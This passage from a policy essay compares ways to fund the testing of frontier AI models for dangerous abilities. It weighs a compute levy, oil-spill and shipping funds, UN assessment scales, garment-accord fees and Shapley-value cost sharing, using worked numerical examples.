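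It's also debatable whether safety from someone else's product counts as a benefit. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to break his windows is better off than if he had refused, but nobody thinks he owes the money. If people have a right not to face the danger, tests only protect what was already theirs, and the developer should pay. But it seems fairer to ask voters for part of the cost if they have encouraged companies to build advanced AI for the sake of medicines and economic growth. Taxpayer funding is therefore easiest to defend for work with no obvious party to charge, such as studying foreign models or dangers nobody yet knows how to test for, and hardest to defend for routine tests of a rich company's new product.

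### A charge on computing power

A government can also collect from the users of AI without billing each of them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that an industry funds and a government agency supervises, to regulate frontier developers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers. Compute providers, the companies that supply computing power, would pay an assessment to fund the AI body and pass the cost on to all their customers.

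This would reach payers that a charge on developers would miss. A Chinese company that runs its model in American data centres would contribute through its hosting bill, and so would a start-up using an open-weight model downloaded for free. No single developer would supply enough money to have much influence over the SRO. Thomas prefers this source to congressional appropriations because he considers them unstable, and CAISI's budget history supports his view. The SRO would set its own budget, subject to the supervising agency's approval. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum, each a share of what buyers spend on compute, to keep the SRO from running short of money or growing without limit.

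Thomas doesn't suggest percentages. If buyers spent $200 billion a year on compute in the United States and the law set the limits at 0.05 and 0.15 percent, the SRO could collect between $100 million and $300 million a year. It might well need that much, since Thomas expects a good AI engineer to cost about $1 million a year. The Institute for Progress budget implies a staff of about 200, who would cost roughly $70 million a year at its rate of $350,000 each and $200 million at Thomas's.

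If compute spending then grew to $800 billion, the minimum assessment would rise to $400 million, even if there wasn't four times as much to test. Most evaluation costs don't grow in proportion to the market, so a percentage that fell as spending rose would fit better.

Users also might not bear the charge. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that the party that pays a tax to the government may not be the one that ends up poorer. In the textbook formula, buyers bear a share of S/(S + D), where S and D measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. If supply responds twice as strongly as demand, buyers bear two-thirds. But when every data centre is full and a new one takes years to build, supply hardly responds, so providers would have to absorb most of the charge. Users would pay more only later, after providers had built less capacity than they would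 have without the charge.

A charge on purchases of compute could also miss much of what Google uses, because Google trains frontier models in its own data centres. Faivre and Cen warn that such a charge would encourage other large firms to build their own data centres too. They suggest charging for internal use at a fixed amount per unit of computing, because a company doesn't pay itself a price from which to take a percentage. Applying Thomas's statutory limits would then require an estimate of what the internal computing was worth. Firms could also avoid the charge by moving the work abroad, which is easier for a training run than for a business with American customers.

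Compute use tracks benefit only loosely. A film studio that rents chips to render visual effects would pay even though it gets no particular benefit from AI testing. A law firm that saves thousands of hours with modest AI use would pay very little. Compute use also tracks risk to some extent, since training the most capable models takes a lot of computing.

Thomas doesn't rely on the assessment for everything. He suggests a public register of open-weight models that are safe to deploy, with the public paying for the first test. If a model fails, anyone who wants it retested with a proposed fix pays for the second test. This follows the benefit principle closely, because everyone can use the first result, while the second test mainly helps whoever asked for it.

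### Earmarked and general revenue

Thomas's assessment would go directly to the body that does the testing, but an ordinary tax might pay for something else. Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes of an AI tax: discouraging harm, redistributing gains and paying for oversight. A tax for oversight only has to raise enough money, so it doesn't need to match the harm each company does. They think user fees or taxes on unusually high profits may suit that purpose.

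Unless the law earmarks the revenue, though, legislators can spend it on whatever they like. American fuel taxes go to the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for roads. California raised its tobacco taxes after a 2016 vote and directed part of the money to public programmes, including school lessons on avoiding tobacco. Faivre and Cen see a trade-off, since earmarked money reaches its purpose but governments can't move it when needs change.

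Wicksell's theory favours earmarking, because people can judge whether a service is worth its price only if they know which tax pays for it. If a compute tax raised $200 million for general revenue and Congress went on giving CAISI $10 million, users would pay twenty times the cost of the service they received. But an earmarked budget rises and falls with whatever the government taxes. A slump in data-centre spending would cut the money for testing even though the models were no less dangerous, so the testers would need a reserve.

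Faivre and Cen also point out that the US Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. But this procedure excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so Congress could perhaps pass a compute tax this way and still need 60 senators to make testing mandatory.

### Oil-spill funds

Since the 1970s, oil companies have paid a charge on their use of a risky service, the shipping of oil by sea. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) compensate victims of tanker spills in member countries when the shipowner and its insurer don't cover the full damage. The money comes from companies and other bodies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year.

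Under the formula in IOPC Funds (2025), member governments decide on a total levy, L, and a company that received t of the T tonnes reported pays L × t/T. The latest levy for administration and smaller claims was £8 million on 1.445 billion tonnes, or about half a penny per tonne. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes would owe £55,355.

For each large spill, the main fund opens a separate account, bills companies for the oil they received in the year before the accident, and returns any surplus at the end. After the tanker *Erika* sank in 1999, the fund levied £118 million and eventually returned £51.2 million. The International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* reports that the levies due in March 2026 totaled £34.5 million and that the main fund was raising its working capital to £19 million. That is more than three times the fund's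 yearly administrative budget. An earmarked AI fund would need this kind of reserve.

The funds have worked fairly well. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts compensation since 1978 at £823 million and the share of contributions paid at 98 percent. Governments are less reliable about reporting how much oil their companies received. At the end of 2025, 30 members had missing reports, including 26 years of reports from the Dominican Republic. If a government's reports or its companies' payments are two years late, the main fund withholds payment on that government's own claims after a spill. Since 2023 the director has also been able to bill companies from estimates. A charge on compute would need similar powers, because it would also depend on what companies and governments chose to report.

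A levy on each tonne of oil received tracks both benefit and risk, since the receiver gains from the same shipment that might spill. But the levy per tonne is the same whether the tanker is sound or rusting, so it gives receivers no direct reward for choosing safer ships. The shipowner's share of the bill has to provide that incentive. Under an agreement with the main group of shipowners' insurers, corrective measures follow if a review finds that either shipowners or oil receivers have borne more than 60 percent of the cost of claims, according to the Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. The latest ten-year review is due in 2026. Governments could use the same kind of review and threshold to divide AI safety costs between developers and users when nobody can defend an exact split.

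The levy doesn't depend on who gains from the compensation, however. In 38 member countries, nobody received any oil that counted toward the levy in 2024, so nobody there owed anything for that year, but the main fund would still compensate them for a spill. Trinidad and Tobago was one of these countries. In February 2024 a barge ran aground off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *TT receives nearly 44m in compensation for 2024 Tobago oil spill*. The fund levied £10 million on oil receivers for that spill.

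A supplementary fund for the largest oil spills treats each member country as having received at least 1 million tonnes of oil, and the government pays for whatever part of that its companies don't. In the most recent levy, in 2017, the minimum came to about £1,500. In its first levy, in 2006, the fund also capped Japan's share at 20 percent, although Japan received almost 32 percent of the oil, and contributors elsewhere made up the difference. The cap lapsed in 2010. American companies would probably ask for a similar cap in an international AI fund that charged by compute.

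### Shipping dues by tonnage

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, collects dues from its member governments. IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991) contains the formula still in use. Members split 2.94 percent of the total equally. Of the remainder, 12.5 percent follows the scale for United Nations dues, which mainly reflects national income, and 87.5 percent follows the tonnage of the ships registered in each country. The agency has used tonnage since its earliest days. IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1959) set each member's dues at a small basic sum plus one share for every 1,000 tons.

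The resulting split is unusual among international budgets. IMO's *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements* lists Liberia as the largest payer in 2025, with £5.5 million of the £37.6 million total. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together owed 39 percent, while Britain owed 2.6 percent and Japan 2.5 percent. The equal part of the formula came to about £6,200 per member.

Liberia can afford this because it can recover the dues from shipowners all over the world, who pay to register their vessels there. Hemmings notes in *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?* that the six largest ship registries had more than half the world's tonnage but only 0.5 percent of its economic output. Hemmings, who works for the campaign group Transport & Environment, argues that tying the agency's funding and governance to tonnage hampers its response to climate change.

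Tonnage tracks risk reasonably well, since any registered ship can sink or spill its cargo, and the country of registration is responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. It tracks benefit mainly because larger registries earn more in fees. Importers benefit greatly from safe shipping but pay for the agency only indirectly, through freight prices.

Member contributions make up £38.1 million of the International Maritime Organization's £43.4 million budget for 2026, according to MarineLink. The agency also charges companies the full cost of assessing the products and substances they submit. An AI agency could do the same, with governments paying dues for the shared tests and developers paying for the extra work on their own models.

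If such an agency charged countries by the computing power on their territory, a small country with many data centres would pay a large share, as Panama does for ships. It could recover the money by taxing the data centres. A country whose companies rented all their computing abroad would owe very little, even if those companies gained a lot from AI or built dangerous models.

### What states without frontier developers owe

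Most governments have no frontier developer to charge. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that the frontier AI states in January 2025 were mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. They warn that the economic gains may go mostly to rich countries, and that most countries may come to rely on foreign AI systems with little influence over how companies develop them.

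These states gain protection when somebody else's testers find a fault. On Lindahl's reasoning they should pay for it, but paying can leave them worse off than if nobody had built AI. Suppose a country gains $5 million a year from using AI. Foreign AI also exposes it to $10 million a year of expected harm, which tests cut to $2 million. The tests are worth $8 million a year to the country, so it is better off paying $4 million for them than going without. But even with the tests, AI leaves it only $3 million better off than if nobody had built it. A $4 million charge would turn that gain into a $1 million loss, and the money would pay for tests of other countries' products.

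A fairer version of the principle would limit each state's payment to its gain from AI minus the harm it still faces. The limit would be $3 million in this example and zero for a state that AI harms more than it helps. Nobody can measure these gains precisely, so a working formula would have to be cruder. The shipping agency's equal minimum is a reasonable model. Splitting 2.94 percent of an $84 million budget equally among 190 countries would come to about $13,000 each. A country that wanted something for itself, such as tests in its own languages, could pay a user charge if it had the means.

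Even a small compulsory payment should come with a vote on the budget. Wicksell's argument depends on consent, and a government with no say over which dangers the testers look for can't reject a service that does little for its people.

With compute monitoring, the benefit principle can require payments in the other direction. A country through which smugglers move chips may gain little from inspecting them, while the United States gains a lot. If those who benefit should pay, the United States should cover at least part of the cost of the inspectors. Dennis and colleagues suggest that frontier states could share some of AI's benefits with other countries, partly to win their help in enforcing export controls.

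## The case that those most able to pay should pay most

Charging by benefit can send the largest bills to those who can least afford them. John Stuart Mill made this objection in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), arguing that the weak would suffer most without the state's protection, so a tax in proportion to protection would fall hardest on them. He proposed equal sacrifice instead, meaning that paying should hurt everybody to the same degree.

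Economists later turned this into a formula. Let u(y) be the well-being a person gets from an income of y. Someone who pays t loses u(y) − u(y − t), and equal sacrifice makes that loss the same for everyone. How much each person pays then depends on how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If u is the logarithm of income, everyone pays the same percentage. If u is −1/y, the value of a dollar falls faster and the percentage rises with income. In that case, when a person on $80,000 pays $800, a person on $2,500 pays 79 cents. Economists disagree about which formula for u is right, but under either one the richer person pays many more dollars for the same protection.

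The argument applies easily to countries, because a government's people ultimately pay its bill. It is a poor fit for companies, because they don't suffer and the cost falls on their shareholders, staff or customers. A huge company's shareholders may include nurses saving for retirement, while a small laboratory may belong to three billionaires. A more practical reason to charge large companies more is that a fee trivial to them could put a small company out of business.

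### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The best-known version of this principle for countries is in climate law. Under the United Nations climate convention of 1992, countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". This means that every country has a duty to act, but some must do more. The convention listed the rich countries that had to help pay poorer countries' costs. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the phrase and dropped the list. It still obliges developed countries to provide money, but only encourages others to do so.

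The phrase combines two reasons for paying. "Responsibilities" refers at least partly to past emissions, and "capabilities" to money and technology. Negotiators did not have to choose between them in 1992 because the rich countries had also emitted the most. Since then, China has become the largest emitter, and Singapore and Qatar, which were never on the list of payers, have become richer than many of the countries on it. The United States has always denied that the phrase makes it liable for anything.

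With AI, the two reasons already apply to different countries. Norway and Switzerland are rich but have no frontier developer, while China has several and an income per person close to the world average. A treaty that used the phrase would have to state how much each reason counts and include a way to update the list of payers.

### Whether means alone create a duty

Henry Shue, who argued that those who make a mess should clean it up, also defended ability to pay. He argued that among parties who are all bound to contribute to a common effort, those with the most should normally give the most. This principle determines how to divide a duty among those who share it, but another principle has to establish who they are. Walmart, for example, earns far more than any AI start-up, but few people would say it should pay for testing AI models.

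Defenders of a wider duty can point to rescue cases. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even though he did nothing to put the child there. If a model might help someone start a pandemic and its developer won't pay for tests, a rich country that could easily fund them is in much the same position as the passer-by. But if someone pushed the child in and is still there, that person should do the rescuing.

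The rescue case supports Simon Caney's view that those with means should cover the costs that the responsibility principle leaves unassigned. With AI, these would include the cost of testing models when nobody can charge their makers. Ability to pay can also determine how developers split their share of the bill, because all of them are already obliged to contribute.

### How the United Nations measures a country's means

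The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) reaffirms that members should share costs "broadly according to capacity to pay" and sets each country's percentage for 2025 to 2027. Some weapons inspectorates use adjusted versions of the same scale.

The calculation starts with gross national income, the total income of a country's residents. Statisticians average it over three years (2020 to 2022) and over six (2017 to 2022), work out a scale for each period, and average the two scales. For a low- or middle-income country, they subtract an eighth of its foreign debt from each year's income.

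Countries with below-average income per person then get a discount of 0.8 × (1 − y/T), where y is the country's income per person after the debt adjustment and T is the average for all members. T was $11,897 for the three-year period and $11,473 for the six-year one. A country at half the average gets a 40 percent discount, and countries above the average make up the difference.

Finally, the Assembly applies three limits. No member pays less than 0.001 percent, no least developed country (a UN category for the poorest and most fragile economies) pays more than 0.01 percent, and no member pays more than 22 percent. The UN classed Bangladesh as a least developed country when it set this scale. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) shows the steps for every member.

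| Share in percent | United States | China | Germany | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World income | 24.976 | 18.448 | 4.521 | 0.460 |
| After debt adjustment | 25.283 | 18.354 | 4.576 | 0.455 |
| After low-income discount | 25.283 | 19.319 | 5.416 | 0.169 |
| After floor and least developed country ceiling | 25.283 | 19.374 | 5.431 | 0.010 |
| After 22 percent ceiling | 22.000 | 20.004 | 5.692 | 0.010 |

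The research institute IISD puts the UN's regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion. At these rates, the United States owes about $759 million, China $690 million and Bangladesh $345,000. Bangladesh would owe almost $16 million if it paid by its share of world income. The low-income discount cuts that to about $5.8 million, and the special ceiling lowers it further, to $345,000.

### What the 22 percent ceiling does to everyone else

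The ceiling cuts the American share by 3.283 percentage points, about $113 million a year, which other members have to pay. China pays 0.63 points of this, or roughly $22 million. Most other members that aren't at the floor or the least developed country ceiling pay about 4.8 percent more than they otherwise would. They include India, where income per person is less than a fifth of the world average.

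The ceiling also exempts the United States from funding the low-income discount, which is calculated at an earlier step. The U.S. share doesn't change at that step, while Germany's rises by 18 percent. Germany ends up paying 26 percent more than its share of world income, and the United States 12 percent less. Some committee members have discussed capping the premium at 20 percent, but others objected that this would undo part of the relief for poorer countries.

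The Assembly lowered the ceiling from 25 percent in 2001, after the US Congress had made paying its arrears conditional on a cut. There is a decent argument for some ceiling, since an organisation that gets half its money from one member is in trouble when that member stops paying. But the cost that the ceiling shifts to other members is unpredictable. It was 8.467 points in the 2007 to 2009 scale and 0.762 points in the 2016 to 2018 scale.

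A ceiling would work much worse for a handful of AI companies. Four developers that each pay at most 22 percent can cover only 88 percent of a bill. Suppose instead that there were six developers, whose shares by revenue were 50, 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent. A 22 percent ceiling would limit the largest developer's share, and redistributing the excess among the others would push the second largest over the ceiling too. After its excess was also redistributed, the two smallest would each pay 9.3 percent, nearly double their original share.

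### Measuring a company's means

The UN committee doesn't use the income measure it thinks is best in theory. That measure would include the money migrants send home, but by June 2024 only 65 members had supplied the figures for 2022. Companies keep more detailed accounts than many countries do, but which figure lawmakers choose from them matters even more.

Profit is what a company has left after paying its costs, but a charge based on it could miss companies with large revenues. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). A charge of 1 percent of profit would have collected nothing from OpenAI and $200,000 from a small developer that made a profit of $20 million in the same quarter.

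OpenAI was hardly poor, though. Its revenue of $10 billion and loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of about $20.9 billion in three months, and investors were willing to fund the gap. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site. Including that pay would raise the loss to $13.5 billion.

Basing contributions on profit also rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose two developers each have revenue of $40 billion. One spends $35 billion and makes a profit, while the other spends $50 billion trying to overtake it. The first would pay the whole bill for testing both companies' models. The European Union's supervision fee for large online platforms has a similar flaw, because the law caps it at a share of profit.

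Revenue is harder than profit to reduce by spending more. A charge of 0.1 percent of revenue would have cost OpenAI $10 million for the quarter. However, AI companies count revenue differently. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at about $17 billion, but Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. If the two companies split a bill in proportion to their reported revenue, OpenAI would pay 37 percent. If counting its partners' sales in full raised its revenue by 40 percent, it would pay 45 percent. A law that bases charges on revenue therefore has to set one counting method for all companies.

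A charge based on revenue also requires a rule for which revenue counts. Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion came mostly from advertising. If Alphabet and OpenAI split a bill by total revenue, with OpenAI's annual revenue estimated as four times its third-quarter figure, Alphabet would pay about 90 percent. Counting only revenue from AI would be fairer in principle, but Alphabet would then have to report how much of its search advertising depends on AI, and it would have a strong incentive to give a low figure.

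Market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it is a reasonable guide to how much money the company could raise. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, but until they do, outsiders learn their value mainly from funding rounds. Share prices also swing widely, so a testing budget tied to them would too.

For a company with rich investors and no profits, development spending is probably the best measure of ability to pay. But by that measure, a company spending the last of its cash looks as wealthy as one that can afford to keep spending. A charge on either revenue or development spending, whichever is larger, would cover both established companies with high revenue and new ones that have raised a lot of money.

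The UN's long averaging periods would suit neither. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 2.6 times that of a year earlier. At that growth rate, a company's three-year average revenue is only about half its current annual revenue.

### Size thresholds and the jumps they create

Legislators have mostly used developers' financial means to decide whether a rule covers them at all. Coverage under New York's RAISE Act depends on revenue alone. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress has two tiers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the duties each tier adds.

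| | Revenue | AI development spending | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Over $500 million a year | No test | Disclosure statement and a share of the state's costs |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months | Ongoing assessment by an IVO |

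A developer must meet both of the FRONTIER Act's tests to enter a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion in three years but earned only $40 million would need neither an audit nor an IVO, although it would still have to publish reports on its models and tell the government about serious incidents. The revenue test therefore exempts some very well-funded companies from the audit and IVO requirements because they sell little.

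Thresholds also create sudden jumps in cost. Suppose New York spends $6 million a year on its scheme and five developers already share the cost. If a sixth developer's revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million, its bill under equal shares would go from nothing to $1 million, half of its extra revenue. If shares were proportional to revenue and the other five earned $200 billion in total, it would pay only about $15,000. The act doesn't specify which method to use.

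The FRONTIER Act could burden developers more at its lower threshold than at its upper one. If an audit cost $2 million a year, a developer just above the lower threshold would spend about 0.6 percent of its development budget on it, but perhaps 12 percent of its revenue. At the upper threshold, an IVO charging $10 million a year would cost a developer about 0.3 percent of its development spending and 0.6 percent of its revenue. Companies near a threshold could delay sales or move work into a subsidiary to stay below it. The Act makes both harder by counting affiliates and using a three-year window.

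The UN has the same problem, because a country just below the average income gets a small discount, while one just above it has to help fund everybody else's. In the committee's six-year example, funding the discounts adds 13.6 percent to its share. Until 1979 all members helped fund the discount, which made the jump smaller but left some countries just below the average paying more overall.

Income tax avoids such jumps by applying a higher rate only to income above the threshold, and a developer charge could do the same. At 0.02 percent of revenue above $500 million, a company with $501 million would pay $200 and one with $40 billion would pay $7.9 million. Duties are harder to scale this way because a company can't carry out a fraction of an audit, but a common fund could pay part of the cost for companies just above the threshold.

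### Sliding fees for garment factories

Clothing brands pay for shared safety work on a sliding scale. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, brands and trade unions signed a binding agreement to inspect factories. The International Accord's *Information Pack for Brands and Retailers* (2026) describes its successor, under which each brand's fee depends on the value of the clothes it buys from the countries covered and on how many factories it uses there. The brands also promise to agree on prices that let their suppliers afford repairs.

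The largest clothing brands pay the International Accord the most money, but a much smaller share of their purchases than the smallest brands pay. The Accord charges separate fees for its central office and for each country's programme. The central office fee for 2026 ranges from $262 to $57,750 (International Accord, 2025). The International Accord's *2023 Bangladesh CSSP Annual Signatory Fees Year 3* (2025) lists another $400 to $84,000 for the Bangladesh programme. A brand that buys $500,000 of clothes from three Bangladeshi factories pays $662 in all, or 0.13 percent of its purchases. One that buys $30 million from eight factories pays $5,300, or about 0.02 percent, and one that buys $2 billion pays $141,750, or 0.007 percent.

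The scale has more than twenty steps, but some of the jumps between them are still large. A brand with 30 factories pays $19,075 if it buys $99 million of clothes from Bangladesh and $43,750 if it buys $100 million. It can easily afford the difference, which may be why the organisers tolerate the jump.

A programme with fewer payers may need higher fees. The International Accord's *2026 Pakistan Accord Annual Signatory Fees Year 1* (2025) lists fees from $2,750 to $203,500, and the lowest is nearly seven times the lowest fee for Bangladesh. The Pakistan programme is newer and presumably has to spread its fixed costs over less trade.

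The Accord's fees depend more on how much business a brand does in dangerous factories than on its wealth, so a luxury company that buys little from Bangladesh pays little. Better Work, a factory programme run by two international agencies, bases its fees on both. Its *Working Together in 2026* sets one charge of $14,200 to $140,800 based on a brand's total clothing revenue, and adds another of $9,000 to $96,800 based on the number of factories. A $20 billion brand with 10 factories pays $149,800, while a $900 million brand with 300 factories pays $111,000. Government donors cover part of the remaining cost. An AI scheme could copy this fairly directly, with one charge based on a developer's size and another based on the number of models it submits for testing.

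### Small developers and competition

If six companies split CAISI's full budget equally, each would pay $14 million. That would be 0.035 percent of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion a year and 14 percent for one that earns $100 million. A large developer might welcome such a fee if it kept smaller rivals out. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit from an increase in its own costs if the increase hurts its competitors more.

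A charge that rises with ability to pay removes most of that advantage. But exempting small developers from testing as well as payment would be a mistake, because a small company can train a dangerous model, and better methods keep making this cheaper. The government should choose which models to test based on what they might do, and consider developers' finances only when deciding who pays.

Charging companies according to their ability to pay would make large developers pay for some of their competitors' tests. They can reasonably object when a competitor has a rich parent company or has just raised billions of dollars, so the measure of ability to pay should include the parent's wealth and recent fundraising. Their objection is weaker when the competitor is small and has no such backing. Its tests would cost them little, and they would also suffer if its model caused a disaster and governments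 restricted the whole industry.

The effect on prices would be small too. If OpenAI and Anthropic alone paid the whole $84 million and passed it all on to customers, their prices would rise by less than a tenth of a percent, based on their third-quarter revenue.

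## One budget divided by each rule: a worked example

Cost-sharing rules are easiest to compare when they divide the same bill. In this invented example, three frontier developers, A, B and C, have models that need tests for dangerous abilities. A's models are the weakest and need only a basic suite, which costs $40 million. B's need the basic suite plus $60 million of further tests. C's need all of that plus another $100 million of advanced tests. One centre can build all these tests for $200 million, and a test built for one developer serves the others at no extra cost.

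Company A earns $10 billion a year, B earns $60 billion and C earns $30 billion. C trains the biggest models and uses 70 percent of the three companies' training compute, while B uses 25 percent and A uses 5 percent.

| Bill in $ million | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| In proportion to revenue | 20 | 120 | 60 |
| In proportion to compute | 10 | 50 | 140 |
| Each layer of tests split among those who need it | 13.3 | 43.3 | 143.3 |
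| *Cost of going it alone* | *40* | *100* | *200* |

Revenue is used here as a proxy for ability to pay, and compute as a very rough proxy for risk. C's highest bill is more than twice its lowest. But no bill in the table exceeds 0.7 percent of the company's revenue, so all three companies can afford their bills under every rule. They would argue about whether the bill is fair and whether they would do better to leave.

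### Splitting the tests layer by layer

All three developers use the basic suite, so under the layer rule each pays a third of its $40 million cost. B and C each pay $30 million for the further tests, and C alone pays for the advanced tests.

Economists call this the airport problem. A runway long enough for a large plane also serves every smaller one, just as C's tests include everything A needs. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) shows that a rule already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value, a general method for dividing joint costs that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Ranchers who share an irrigation ditch commonly use the same rule, according to *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014).

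To find the Shapley value, imagine the developers signing up one at a time, each paying whatever its arrival adds to the cost. A pays $40 million if it signs first and nothing if anyone has signed before it. It comes first in two of the six possible orders, so its average is $80 million divided by six, or $13.3 million. B pays $100 million in the two orders where it comes first, $60 million in the one where it follows A but precedes C, and nothing after C, which averages $43.3 million. The general formula is

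xᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [c(S) − c(S without i)]

Here xᵢ is the bill for party i, n is the number of parties, and c(S) is the lowest cost of serving a group S. The sum runs over every group that includes i, and s is the number of members in the group. The factorials give the share of sign-up orders in which i joins right after the group's other members and before everyone else.

Shapley proved that only one method meets four conditions. First, the bills add up to the total cost. Second, two parties that add the same amount to every group's cost pay the same. Third, a party that adds nothing to any group's cost pays nothing. Fourth, if the centre divides its staff and computing costs separately, each party's two bills add up to what it would have paid had the centre divided them together. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, gives another reason to favour this method, which is the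 only one that treats identical parties alike and never raises a party's bill when that party becomes cheaper to serve. A developer's bill therefore never rises because it made its models easier to test.

The condition that identical parties pay the same is open to dispute because "identical" refers only to costs. Two developers that need the same tests get the same bill even if one earns fifty times as much. In the example, C pays 0.48 percent of its revenue under the layer rule and B pays 0.07 percent. Anyone who thinks contributions should depend on ability to pay will dislike that difference.

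Thomson describes a weighted version of the layer rule, in which the users of each layer split its cost in proportion to some weight. Using revenue as the weight takes ability to pay into account, and A then pays $4 million, B $64 million and C $132 million. B pays more than under equal splitting within each layer, but still pays nothing for the advanced tests that only C needs.

The rule can be expensive for whoever needs the last layer. Young reproduces the charges the rule would have set at Birmingham airport in 1968–69. The runway for a Boeing 707 cost 79 percent more than the one for a Fokker Friendship, the least demanding plane, but the charge per landing was 33 times as high. This was because only 22 landings a year, all by 707s, shared the cost of the last stretch. Similarly, C alone pays for the last layer of tests. If a fourth developer, D, needed the same tests, C's bill would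 fall from $143.3 million to $80 million. C therefore has a strong financial interest in persuading the testers that its rivals' models are dangerous enough to need those tests too.

The Birmingham charges divide costs among landings rather than airlines, and a testing centre would similarly have to choose between dividing costs among models and among companies. Suppose A and B have one model each and C has three, each of which needs every test. If costs are divided among models, A pays $8 million, B $23 million and C $169 million. Dividing them among companies rewards mergers. If A and B merged, their joint bill would fall from $56.7 million to $50 million and C would pay the difference. Young illustrates the problem with a mathematician on a lecture tour, whose air fare could be split by sponsor or by lecture, and he thinks the right choice depends on the context. For tests that the centre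 builds once and reuses, dividing costs among companies seems better, since C's second and third models add nothing to the cost of building the tests.

### Who would do better alone

The stand-alone cost of a party or group is what it would pay to provide the service for itself alone. A division of the bill is in the core if it covers the whole cost and no party or group pays more than its stand-alone cost.

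Three developers can form seven groups, but Thomson shows that when needs are nested like this, it is enough to check the groups that start with the smallest user. So A must pay no more than $40 million, and A and B together no more than $100 million. Equal shares fail, because A would pay $66.7 million for tests it could build for $40 million. Revenue shares fail too, because B would pay $120 million for tests it could build for $100 million. Compute shares and the layer rule both pass, with A and B together paying $60 million under compute shares and $56.7 million under the layer rule.

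The same test can be stated in terms of subsidy. C's advanced tests add $100 million to the bill, so if C pays less than that, A and B subsidize tests they don't use. Under revenue shares, C pays $60 million, and A and B cover the remaining $40 million.

If joining is voluntary, one company's departure can lead others to leave. Suppose the centre charges by revenue and B leaves to build its own tests for $100 million. A and C still need the full $200 million set, and splitting it by revenue now charges A $50 million and C $150 million. A can build its own tests for $40 million, so it leaves too, and C must pay the whole $200 million. The three companies end up spending $340 million on what they could have had for $200 million. C loses the most, because it was saving the most compared with building alone before B left. It would have been much better off offering to pay $100 million at the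 start.

The compute-share rule passes partly because of the numbers in the example. It passes whenever A has at most a fifth of the compute and C has at least half. If the split were 20, 40 and 40 percent, A and B would together pay $120 million and could save $20 million by leaving as a pair. The layer rule passes whatever each layer costs, because no group pays for a layer that none of its members uses.

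Passing the test is a fairly weak reason to choose a rule, though, because C could pay anything from $100 million to $200 million without breaking it. Thomson lists several rules that always pass, and some sound equally fair. If bills are as equal as the test allows, A pays $40 million, B $60 million and C $100 million. If the savings from sharing are as equal as possible, A pays nothing, B $50 million and C $150 million. Both rules aim for equality, but A's bill depends on whether the developers choose to equalise bills or savings.

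When needs aren't nested, the Shapley value can charge a group more than it would pay on its own. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, applied it to 18 Swedish municipalities, sorted into six groups, that could share a water supply. Three neighbouring groups would together have paid 27.69 million kronor for water they could have supplied to themselves for 27.26 million. This can't happen if a newcomer never adds more to the cost of a large group than to the cost of a smaller group within it. That condition holds for nested tests. It also holds if all developers need a common suite of tests, but one needs extra biology tests and another needs extra cybersecurity tests.

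It might not hold for security, because keeping three rivals' model weights apart in one building could be much harder than keeping two apart. Young gives a case in which each party alone would pay 6, any two together 7, and all three 11. Sharing among all three is cheapest, since a pair and a third party on its own would pay 13 in total. But if no pair may pay more than 7, the three can pay at most 10.5, which is less than the 11 needed. The core is therefore empty, meaning that under any division some pair would pay less by leaving.

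Other methods, such as the nucleolus, always stay in the core when there is one. The nucleolus makes the worst-treated group as well off as possible, and in the developers' case it gives sensible bills of $20 million, $40 million and $140 million. But in the Swedish case it would have cut one group's bill by about half a million kronor when the total cost rose by 4 million. Young proved that with five or more parties, no method that always stays in the core can guarantee that a party never pays less because a group it belongs to has become more expensive to serve.

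### Voluntary members and legal duties

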